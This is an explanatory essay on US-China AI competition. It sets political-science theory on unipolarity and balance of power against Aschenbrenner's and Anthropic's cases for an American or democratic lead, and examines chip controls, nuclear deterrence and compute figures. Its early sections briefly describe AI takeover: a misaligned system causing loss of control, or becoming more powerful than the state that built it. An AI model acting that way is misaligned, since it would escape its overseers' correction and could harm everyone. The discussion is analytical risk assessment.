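# American AI dominance or a balance of power with China: the arguments and their risks

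## What unipolar and multipolar mean for AI, and who leads now

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that the world will be safer and freer if the United States gains a commanding lead, because its values differ from those of the Chinese Communist Party. Others think that a world with two or more AI powers would be safer, or that trying to dominate is the main danger.

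Political scientists have argued for decades over much the same question about armies and nuclear weapons, and the AI debate uses their terms.

### Polarity among states

Polarity is the distribution of power among states. In a unipolar world, one state is so far ahead that no rival or coalition can check it. A bipolar world has two powers able to check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. A multipolar world has several, as Europe had before 1914. "Balance of power" covers both bipolar and multipolar worlds.

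Polarity is hard to measure. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes how some scholars add up military strength, economic output, industry and population. They call the world unipolar if one state holds half the total, bipolar if two states together do, and multipolar if it takes three or more. Most scholars rely on judgment instead, and three analyses of the year 1919 reached three different conclusions. Scholars also disagree about the present. Some see a new bipolar contest between Washington and Beijing, some see a slow drift towards multipolarity, and a few still see the United States as the only pole. The Stimson Center itself describes the present as "unbalanced multipolarity", with a few states clearly in front and power spreading to those behind them.

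### The older dispute

Kenneth Waltz thought the world was safest with two great powers. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, traced the danger of a multipolar world to its alliances. Partners of roughly equal strength need one another, so the weakest or most adventurous partner tends to set policy for all. When Austria-Hungary marched in 1914, for example, Germany had to follow. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could disown Britain and France over their Suez intervention because it did not depend on them. Two superpowers also know whom to watch, whereas uncertainty about who is stronger multiplies as the number of powers grows (Waltz, 2000). Superpowers do overreact, building needless weapons and sometimes fighting limited wars, but Waltz thought this a lesser evil than the miscalculations that bring great powers to war.

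Waltz attributed the long peace between Washington and Moscow partly to bipolarity and in large part to nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, more of them don't make it safer. Conventional weapons have no such threshold, so each side must keep comparing its forces with the other's. If AI resembles conventional weapons in this respect, a race between two AI powers would be more anxious than the nuclear stand-off Waltz described.

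William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power is the safest kind, and that American preponderance after the Soviet collapse was both durable and peaceful. In his view, no state could hope to beat the United States, so the old rivalry over world leadership disappeared. Weaker states found it easier to side with the leader than to oppose it, and the leader had the means and the motive to calm disputes among them. The main threat he saw was American withdrawal from world affairs.

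Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011/12), replied that this argument covers only wars between the strongest states. He agreed that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argued that a weak state in a dispute with the sole great power has no other to protect it. The weak state cannot be sure how long the great power's restraint will last, so it may arm itself, and the great power may go to war to stop it. If the great power withdraws instead, the other major powers are free to fight among themselves.

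Monteiro backed this with a count of wars between states. The last row below groups his figures by calendar year instead.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| One such war every | 4 years | 15 years | 5½ years |

A "great-power year" is one year of one great power's existence, so a period with six great powers adds six every year. Unipolarity looks far worse than any earlier system when war is measured against great-power years, but somewhat better than multipolarity when it is measured against calendar years. Neither measure reflects the size of the two world wars. Bipolarity does best on both, which favours Waltz, though samples of three and four wars are too small to settle much. Monteiro himself called the unipolar era too short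 to test his theory.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of why states that want only safety still arm against each other. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive arms look the same as offensive ones. Even peaceful states then behave like aggressors, because striking first is the safest course. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone when defence is easier and the two kinds of arms look different.

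Jervis also argued that the worse it would be to fall under another state's power, the less a state can risk trusting it, so extreme differences in values make the security dilemma worse. Advocates of American dominance see such a difference between the United States and China, and it gives them a reason to want a lead. Beijing sees the same difference, so it has reason to fear an American lead.

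### What AI adds

The AI debate is mostly about systems that do not yet fully exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses several definitions, most of which also require some ability to act without supervision. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals and, if capable enough, may cause loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it.

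Compute is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips are physical goods, so a government can try to keep them from a rival. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify it. Once the parameters are public, nobody can withdraw them. A lead in AI is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and open-weight releases by the leader tend to shorten it.

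With AI, polarity applies both to states and to AI systems. A single state could dominate all others and still run many different AI systems, built by competing companies and set to watch one another. The world would then be unipolar among states and multipolar among systems. One system could also become more powerful than the state that built it. The system would then be the dominant power, and its country would have gained nothing. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to tilt world politics reliably towards either side. This distinguishes a very powerful AI from a very powerful America, which talk of "winning" tends to merge. The first would lead to the second only if the AI were aligned.

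The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the largest possible lead. In the definition that Mateusz quotes, it is an advantage "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". That goes well beyond unipolarity. Monteiro distinguished a unipole, which is stronger than all other states but cannot control them, from a hegemon, which can. After the Cold War the United States was a unipole rather than a hegemon, because China, Russia and other nuclear powers could still deter it and lesser states often acted independently. Monteiro explicitly limited his theory to that situation. So the record since 1990, whether or not one reads it as peaceful, offers some evidence about a world in which the United States is well ahead in AI and China can still defend itself, but very little about one in which China cannot.

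### Who leads in 2026

American companies lead in frontier AI, but Drexel (2026) wrote at the end of June, in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, that Chinese laboratories tend to trail them by only months, at a fraction of the cost. Drexel, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wants Washington to compete harder with Beijing, so he has little reason to flatter the Chinese side, though his essay is opinion and contains no measurements. American firms also have considerably more compute, while cheap Chinese open-weight models are winning users abroad. Among states, then, frontier AI is close to bipolar, with the United States ahead. Drexel thinks it unlikely that either country will gain a large enough lead to spread its values unchallenged for long.

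### The case for dominance in four claims

Someone who wants the United States to seek a decisive lead has to defend four claims:

1. A decisive lead in AI is possible.
2. The United States can get it and keep it.
3. The United States would use it better than China would.
4. Seeking it does not cause a worse disaster on the way.

Mateusz splits the argument in a similar way and complains that people usually debate only the conclusion and treat the rest as background. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept some and reject others.

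Whether a decisive lead is possible depends largely on nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could ever disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy every means of retaliation at once, with no realistic test beforehand, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Advocates of racing reply that AI systems could take over AI research and build ever stronger successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, until the leader's technology is far beyond anything that exists today. Mateusz answers that nobody knows what this process requires or where it stops.

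He adds that superior power often fails to produce control, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people live with stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak example, as he half concedes, because no modern state has much to gain by trying harder. The wars are better evidence because the United States spent heavily on them and still did not get the governments it wanted.

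A country that gains a lead may not keep it. The United States was first to the atomic bomb, and Drexel recalls that many of the bomb's developers expected a lasting advantage, but the monopoly lasted four years. A lead of months in AI would matter only if its holder could turn it into a permanent advantage before the follower caught up, which again depends heavily on self-improvement. If AI research speeds up sharply once machines do most of it, a few months could become a very large gap in capability. If it does not, the follower would catch up within months. Drexel rejects breakaway dominance mainly because he expects no such takeoff, so his argument will not persuade anyone who does expect one.

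People who argue that the United States would use its power better than China are comparing two countries holding the same power. Those who favour a balance are comparing one country holding that power with nobody holding it, so an American who is certain that Washington would rule the world more kindly than Beijing can still prefer that neither should. It is also unclear who within the United States would hold the power. One of the dangers of a race that Mateusz lists is that a small group, made up of the government and the companies that built the system, might end up with effective power over everyone, including Americans.

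Experts disagree about the dangers of pursuing dominance. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that doing so becomes more dangerous as the systems improve. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness as much as speed, but rivals who believe that everything is at stake have good reason to hide their work. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. In Jervis's terms, this makes offensive and defensive arms hard to tell apart. A technology that promised a decisive advantage would also favour attack,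 and Jervis considered a world with both conditions the most dangerous.

The claims are in tension, because stronger evidence that a decisive lead is possible gives a rival more reason to race, neglect safety, or attack before the leader finishes. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this argument in the report *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz cites. If a decisive lead is impossible, the race could still leave both countries in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons than they had when they began. America could instead seek a lead that improves its bargaining position without giving it control over anyone. The case for this more modest aim does not depend on a decisive lead being possible, but the aim would reassure China only if Chinese leaders believed it was modest.

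Such beliefs can matter more than the technology. Europe's governments in 1914 thought that attackers had the advantage and hurried to strike first. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis argues that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, none of them would have had a reason to hurry.

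## Aschenbrenner's argument that the free world must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "The Free World Must Prevail" in June 2024 as a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on superintelligence. Mateusz counts the essay as one of the two texts that did most to spread the belief that the United States must race. The other is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to secure the lead. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, that China could be that country, and that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. He adds that the United States needs a long lead to have time to make the technology safe.

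### A century of weapons in a decade

Aschenbrenner thinks recursive self-improvement could set off an "intelligence explosion" that takes AI from roughly human level to well above it within months. The leader in AI would then have billions of automated scientists and engineers, which he expects to fit a century of progress in military technology into less than ten years. Robots that build more robot factories would also expand the leader's economy, perhaps by tens of percent a year, so it could outproduce its rivals.

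Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model for the military effect of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, stealth and sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

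The Gulf War shows that better technology can decide a conventional battle. But the coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognizes the nuclear problem but claims that superintelligence would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He argues that better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the rest, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

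### How China stays in contention

Aschenbrenner thought China was still in the AI race, although many Americans in 2024 believed that export controls on chips had eliminated it. He rated Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected Beijing to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms once the Communist Party understood what was at stake.

Chinese firms could already make chips as fine as those in Nvidia's A100, an older AI processor, and Aschenbrenner thought they had a good chance of doing so at large scale within a few years. He didn't see higher manufacturing costs as a major obstacle. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges for a processor, and processors for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would make a data centre less than a quarter more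 expensive. He expected electricity to be the main limit, and China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

So far chips have held China back more than Aschenbrenner expected. The congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2026 that Huawei and other Chinese makers still trailed Nvidia. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission found persistent weaknesses in processors, memory, chipmaking equipment and software, and attributed the gap in computing power mainly to American export controls. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, likewise reports that the controls keep China's armed forces behind. Aschenbrenner's calculation was about money, and he left open whether China could make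 enough good chips, which has been the obstacle.

The controls do not stop all Chinese access to American chips, however. *Chip Nvidia, l’esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026), an article from the Italian news agency AGI, reports a Reuters analysis that found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion running on restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies had also rented American chips in data centres abroad, often in South-East Asia. In the week of the commission's report, Washington moved to close that route by requiring a licence for any large rental.

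Aschenbrenner's low opinion of Chinese models is now out of date. In March 2026 another USCC paper, which Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* describes, concluded that Chinese laboratories had largely closed the performance gap with the best Western models despite their shortage of compute. The commission exists to warn Congress about China, so its alarm about Chinese models should be treated with some caution. For the same reason, its finding that Chinese chips still lag is more persuasive.

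Aschenbrenner was therefore right that China would stay in contention, but it has done so with less hardware than he thought it would need. He expected it to depend heavily on theft. He reckoned that better algorithms could soon be worth as much to American laboratories as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that security was so poor that spies could easily steal them. He thought China would have the practical know-how to use what it stole, since a laboratory that can already run large training jobs needs only the recipe, which someone could pass on in an hour's call. Worse, spies might steal the parameters of a finished system, and China could then use that system to develop better ones.

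Successful theft stays secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it has happened. Distillation, an easier way to copy, means training one model on the outputs of another. According to AGI, Reuters reported in November 2026 that some Chinese companies were using increasingly sophisticated methods to do this with American models. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to lock down their secrets, but that would do little against distillation, because a company can get the outputs it needs as a customer.

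He also suggested that AGI might arrive around 2027, about when some analysts thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan.

### A dictatorship that could not fall

Past dictators needed soldiers, police and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would end this dependence. Robots programmed for perfect obedience could do the policing and fighting, while AI systems watched every citizen and used near-perfect lie detection to find the disloyal. Coups and uprisings would no longer threaten the ruler, whose doctrines could last indefinitely.

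Aschenbrenner points to the Communist Party's record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, but he does not claim to know how the Party would behave with superintelligence. He also says his concern goes beyond a preference for American values. He supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and a free society can discover and correct its mistakes.

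This is a better argument than national pride, and it applies to Washington as well. Obedient robot soldiers would free an American president from dependence on other people just as they would a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a "terrible temptation" to use such power against dissent and hopes the American constitutional tradition will restrain it. But James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that if AI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

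### Two years or two months

*Situational Awareness* argues that a lead would also make AI development safer. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers, and Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or shift much of its compute from making systems stronger to making them trustworthy. It would have time to do this with a two-year lead, but with a lead of only two months it would press on for fear that China would not wait.

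He considers a treaty a "fanciful" solution. In his view, the arms agreements of the 1980s held because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a secret programme would be worth almost any risk, so no agreement between close rivals would last. He would negotiate once it was clear that the United States would win. China's best option would then be to accept American safety rules. In return, Washington would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

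Aschenbrenner warns that the side about to lose would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computers before the gap became permanent. That incentive would peak just when he proposes to make the offer. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, on his account, could soon disarm it, and only American goodwill would enforce the promise afterwards.

A lead improves safety only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety work. A government that believed it was close to permanent supremacy might prefer to keep its whole lead, especially if it could not be sure how far ahead it was.

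### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon argues against a disarming strike in response to Aschenbrenner and other writers. The targets would include submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers in the air and weapons in deep bunkers. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 37 percent. Backups would improve the odds, but without a rehearsal nobody could know by how much.

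Fearon cites an analysis in which Edward Geist argues that, with enough decoys, no computer may be able to interpret the attacker's sensor data. A country worried about its submarines at sea could move some to a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces could not hunt them. It could also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the attacker's own territory.

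Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites the Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. Against 500 nuclear warheads, the same rate would let five through, and each could wreck a city. Warheads also don't have to arrive by missile. Partly in response to American missile defences, Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances under water. Fearon adds that if smugglers can get huge quantities of drugs into a country, a determined state might do the same with small bombs.

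An AI system might shut down the enemy's communications by hacking, without having to find its submarines, but the effect would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner recovered control. Encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect any messages that a command system must still send by radio.

New weapons take time to build, too. Even a brilliantly designed drone swarm needs factories to build it, and then troops or machines that have practised using it. The work involves many small decisions that people in a large organisation disagree about, and intelligence alone does not settle such disagreements. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would shorten these delays, but somebody has to build the first ones. A country a few months ahead in AI might therefore have much better weapon designs but much the same armed forces as before.

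Fearon's case is weakest on speed. If the leader covered decades of progress in a few years, its rival would have to defend itself against weapons it had not imagined. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy officers, but objects that anyone free to invent such powers can win any argument. Still, an attacker needs near certainty while a defender needs only to keep a few weapons usable, so a disarming strike after a lead of months is very unlikely. A strike is harder to rule out if the leader is several years ahead of a rival that has done nothing to prepare.

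Economic superiority would not be enough to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and strength count, and nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

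He does expect that even a partial improvement in the ability to attack nuclear forces would push rivals to build more weapons and might make them quicker to panic in a crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that a government could launch a preventive attack because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was close to being able to disarm it.

### What the atomic monopoly bought

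Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) made a similar proposal to Congress, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first.

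Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that America had to be the first mover and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. Mateusz reports the criticism that the commission offered no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. As he read it in early 2025, the Chinese leadership treated AI as one priority among many and cared most about particular applications. If so, an American crash programme meant to win a race with China might start that race.

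A year later the commission's emphasis had shifted. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* describes November 2025 proposals for stricter chip controls and a national goal in quantum computing, but mentions no AGI programme. One recommendation about the technology race was in a classified annex, so the commission may still have proposed an AGI programme there.

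The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, but the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week, so it is hard to say how much the bombs alone achieved. The monopoly achieved far less against the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating at the London conference of September 1945, but Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without agreement.

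Stalin withdrew his troops from northern Iran in 1946 under American and United Nations pressure. President Truman later claimed to have sent him an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Communist governments meanwhile took control across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift eventually saved the city. The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but this is difficult to know because no one has shown that Stalin intended one.

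The United States also tried to trade its advantage for international control. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Moscow wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Neither side would move first, and the talks failed.

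Baruch's offer resembles the one Aschenbrenner would make to China, and Stalin did not want to accept rules from a position of weakness. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave his scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and they copied it closely. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

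While America had a monopoly on atomic weapons, some people wanted to use it. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against the bomb, argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. Truman's government never adopted such a policy. America had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe.

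Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson. He says that America led on nuclear weapons and used its lead to create the system that limits their spread, and that no other path has worked. But the offer America made during its nuclear monopoly failed. The two superpowers built the system together, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when both had thousands of warheads and neither could disarm the other. Fearon notes that Washington and Moscow came to see a common interest in keeping the bomb from others.

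The nuclear analogy has limits. An AI system might design its successor, so an AI lead could grow, whereas the American nuclear lead shrank. Atomic bombs were also too destructive to use in most disputes, such as the one over elections in Poland, while AI could provide subtler means of pressure, such as cyberattacks. Other differences make the American position weaker today. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while the Soviet Union had none in 1945. AI companies also sell access to their models, which the American government did not do with its bombs.

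### Winning the race without leading the world

Winning a technology race would not by itself make the United States a hegemon. American influence after 1945 depended heavily on aid to Europe, on financial institutions that other countries accepted as legitimate, and on alliances whose members thought they benefited. Better AI could pay for more of this. But if Washington guarded its lead by withholding the technology and restricting trade, it might damage the relationships that made its power acceptable. Even after the Soviet collapse, when American power was at its height, the United States failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

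An overwhelming American lead might also push other countries together. Russia and China would have an obvious reason to cooperate against the United States, and American allies might look for ways to avoid depending on a country that no longer needed them. Political scientists call this balancing. The danger is greatest when the lead is large enough to frighten other countries but too small to stop them from resisting. Once the leader had a decisive advantage, they would have little chance to resist.

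Aschenbrenner wants the winner to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Governments that saw American rule as illegitimate might refuse those norms even at great economic cost. The United States would then have to either accept their refusal or threaten war.

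## Anthropic's plan for a lead held by democracies

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win and then set the terms. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead and bargain from it. He has restated this position several times since October 2024. Every version includes export controls on chips, but his reason for wanting the lead has changed. At first he hoped the lead would win over the rest of the world. By September 2026 he also wanted it to provide time to slow down.

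### Carrots, sticks and chips

The first version of the plan appeared in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, build AI quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. Even a temporary advantage would give the coalition military superiority, which it would use to put pressure on those adversaries. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

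Amodei hoped that autocracies might then change from within. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes his idea that AI would carry information past the censors and that better-educated Chinese citizens would bring about democratic reforms themselves. The Communist Party would have good reason to refuse AI that was supposed to end its rule.

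In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", Amodei rejected many people's conclusion that the export controls had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have such systems. They might then use AI to build better AI and make their lead last.

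If China did get the chips, the world would be bipolar, and Amodei did not expect it to stay balanced. He thought that with equally good AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses and might take the lead "not just for AI but for everything". Waltz's case for two powers offers little reassurance unless there is a point at which a country has enough AI, as there is with nuclear weapons. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that before DeepSeek, three to five companies, all American, could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. This version of the plan kept little of the offer to share AI's benefits.

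A year later, Amodei (2026) discussed the risks of powerful AI, including some at home, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still called China the country most likely to overtake the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him naming AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and can influence many millions of users. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that he thought a government could use to oppress people: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI adviser on strategy. He would forbid democracies to use surveillance or propaganda on their own citizens but would allow them to use both against autocracies.

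Amodei thought democracies could legitimately use autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers to defend themselves, but he worried that a handful of people might control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This concern partly answers the objection that obedient machines would be as dangerous in Washington as in Beijing. He suggested new laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such control. However, the United States could gain a lead over China without passing them.

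### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's fullest statement on China is *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026. The company expects "transformative" AI, which it also calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. It gives three main reasons why democracies should have this AI first.

Anthropic's first reason, which Aschenbrenner also gave, is that a dictatorship with powerful AI would no longer depend on human enforcers. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. More capable AI would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough, and China already exports these technologies to other autocracies.

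The second reason is military. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and that better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

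Finally, Anthropic argues that a close race makes AI less safe. Companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chinese laboratories also publish fewer safety tests than American ones. Anthropic thinks a large lead would give the United States more influence over safety in China.

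This last argument overlooks that American companies are also close behind one another, which a longer lead over China would not change. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of American firms in an outright race for customers and investors. A government could use the time a national lead gives it to restrain these firms, but the lead alone would not restrain them.

Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and thinks that action in 2026 could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It divides the contest into four fronts rather than describing it as a race with a finish line. The most important front is model capability, and the others are adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. A country with slightly worse models might still come out ahead if it adopted them faster and sold them more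 cheaply.

In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. China does not match that year's best systems until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and more countries join the coalition because its technology is better, which strengthens the lead. Washington can press Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers have gained more access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across poorer countries, which gives the Chinese Communist Party influence there.

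Anthropic proposes three policies to bring about the first scenario:

1. Close the loopholes in export controls. This means stopping chip smuggling, ending Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightening the rules on chipmaking equipment and spending more on enforcement.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, including by making it clearly illegal and letting American laboratories share information about it with each other and the government.
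3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American systems before Chinese ones reach them.

The second scenario closely resembles the present, since Anthropic already describes China as a few months behind and says it got that close partly by using rented chips and copied model outputs. The paper therefore compares a much larger American lead with roughly today's gap, which it assumes would be far more dangerous in 2028 because AI systems would be far stronger.

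### What the compute figures measure

Anthropic relies heavily on a gap in compute. It says that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The paper attributes these figures to an analysis of the two companies' product plans, and they match a projection that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025. The figures compare the annual output of two manufacturers, so they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, the output of other Chinese chipmakers, and the American chips that Chinese firms smuggle or rent. The compute a Chinese laboratory can use is a larger share of the American total than 4 percent.

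Anthropic also says that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, citing only "one study". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories already have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Stricter controls should raise the ratio, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

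Even a very large advantage in compute gives a fairly small lead in time. IFP estimates from past trends that 16 times the compute should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, or a little over three months for each doubling. At that rate, 11 times the compute would give a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would take roughly 170 times the compute. Extra compute alone might therefore give a lead at the bottom of Anthropic's range, but not the top. Anthropic expects a longer lead because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because its models increasingly help to build their successors. The upper half of the range depends on that feedback becoming strong.

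All three policies would also be good for Anthropic's business. Its Chinese competitors sell similar services more cheaply or give their models away, and the policies would leave them with fewer chips, less to copy and fewer foreign customers. Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Other American AI firms have made the same argument to Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

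Anthropic chose both the scenarios and the evidence, so readers have reason to check its numbers against those of people with less to gain. Its commercial motives do not make the argument wrong, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its principles.

### How much do Chinese laboratories copy?

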